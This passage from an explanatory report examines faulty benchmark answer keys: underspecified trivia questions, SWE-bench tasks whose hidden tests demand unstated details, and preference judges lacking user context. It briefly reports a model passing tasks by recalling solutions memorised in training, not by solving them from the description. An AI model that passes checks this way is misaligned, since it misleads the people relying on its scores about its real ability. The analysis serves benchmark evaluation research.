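The researchers describe these gains as upper limits because the models that rewrote the questions could see the correct answers. The models may have added clues as well as clarifying the questions. The rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, but a clue doesn't have to repeat the answer. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier labelled it underspecified because historians dispute the cause of death. But the wording is clear enough, and much of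 the difficulty comes from working out who the composer was and how his father died. A rewrite that named the disease would remove most of that difficulty.

The shares are uncertain too. The classifier was right about 77% of the questions in a set that an expert had checked and 71% of those in a larger set. If it wrongly flagged 23% of clear questions, it would flag 23% of a benchmark that had no unclear questions. Its rate of false alarms on TriviaQA must be lower than that, since it flagged only 15.9% of the questions there, but nobody knows how much lower. The researchers also withheld the passages that normally accompany HotpotQA's questions, which may have made some questions less clear than usual. Still, some of the answers marked wrong on these benchmarks are probably reasonable answers to a different reading of the question.

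### Hidden tests that demand unstated details

The clearest cases of faulty answer keys come from programming. SWE-bench gives an agent a real issue and the code, then runs tests that the agent can't see. Those tests come from the human programmer's original change, so they may require details that only that programmer knew.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewing each task. In 38.3% of tasks, at least one reviewer considered the description seriously underspecified, and in 61.1%, at least one thought the tests might reject valid solutions. One task's description said that the program ignored a certain setting, but the hidden test required a warning with an exact wording, which the original programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose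 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original.

The review still missed a lot. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

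- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a particular way of writing the solution. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a working solution with another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single problem with a function called `nthroot_mod`, but the tests covered three.
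- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The person who reported the bug probably didn't care what the new function was called. A fair answer key would accept any name and check what the program does. For `nthroot_mod`, the benchmark should either describe all three problems or test only one.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model struggled with them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. That is still more than the 5% to 10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated in *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that failed all 82 tasks could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

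Some models passed such tasks anyway, probably because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. A model can therefore pass an underspecified test from memory, while a competent programmer who has only the description can fail it.

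OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and researchers found that 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

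The agents in this audit could read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish truly underspecified descriptions from those a programmer could complete by following the project's conventions. The reviewers also found tests that were too lenient and let incomplete solutions pass. The best models had scored 80.3%, so they failed only about 20% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so a high score doesn't prove that a test is sound.

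### Giving judges the missing context

When people or models judge responses by preference, the key is whatever the judges have in mind. Malaviya and colleagues give the example "Is coffee good for you?" A judge may prefer a cheerful answer about antioxidants, but it would be a bad answer for someone with high blood pressure. The researchers had language models generate follow-up questions and answers for 1,881 queries that needed context, such as whether the user has hypertension. They then compared GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash under three conditions (the remaining verdicts were ties):

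| Who saw the context | People preferred GPT-4o | People preferred Gemini | Model judges preferred GPT-4o | Model judges preferred Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40.2% | 48.8% | 39.1% | 53.0% |
| Judges only | 40.9% | 50.5% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| Judges and both models | 52.8% | 33.0% | 68.1% | 31.8% |

The model judges changed which model they preferred when they saw the context, even though the two models being compared had written their responses without it. The human judges changed their preference only when those two models had the context as well, so better responses from GPT-4o may explain the human judges' change. The human judges saw at most 100 queries per row, and Gemini's lead among them in the first row could be chance.

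Context also made judges agree with one another more, by roughly 3 to 11 percentage points depending on the models compared and the type of judge. Most of the increases among human judges weren't statistically significant. With context, judges also relied less on surface features such as style and length when they explained their choices.

Giving the context to both the system and the judges tests how well the system uses information, but the item is then no longer underspecified. Giving it only to the judges shows which users the system's default answers suit. A test of whether the system notices missing information should give the judges the context, such as the user's high blood pressure, and let the system find it out by asking.
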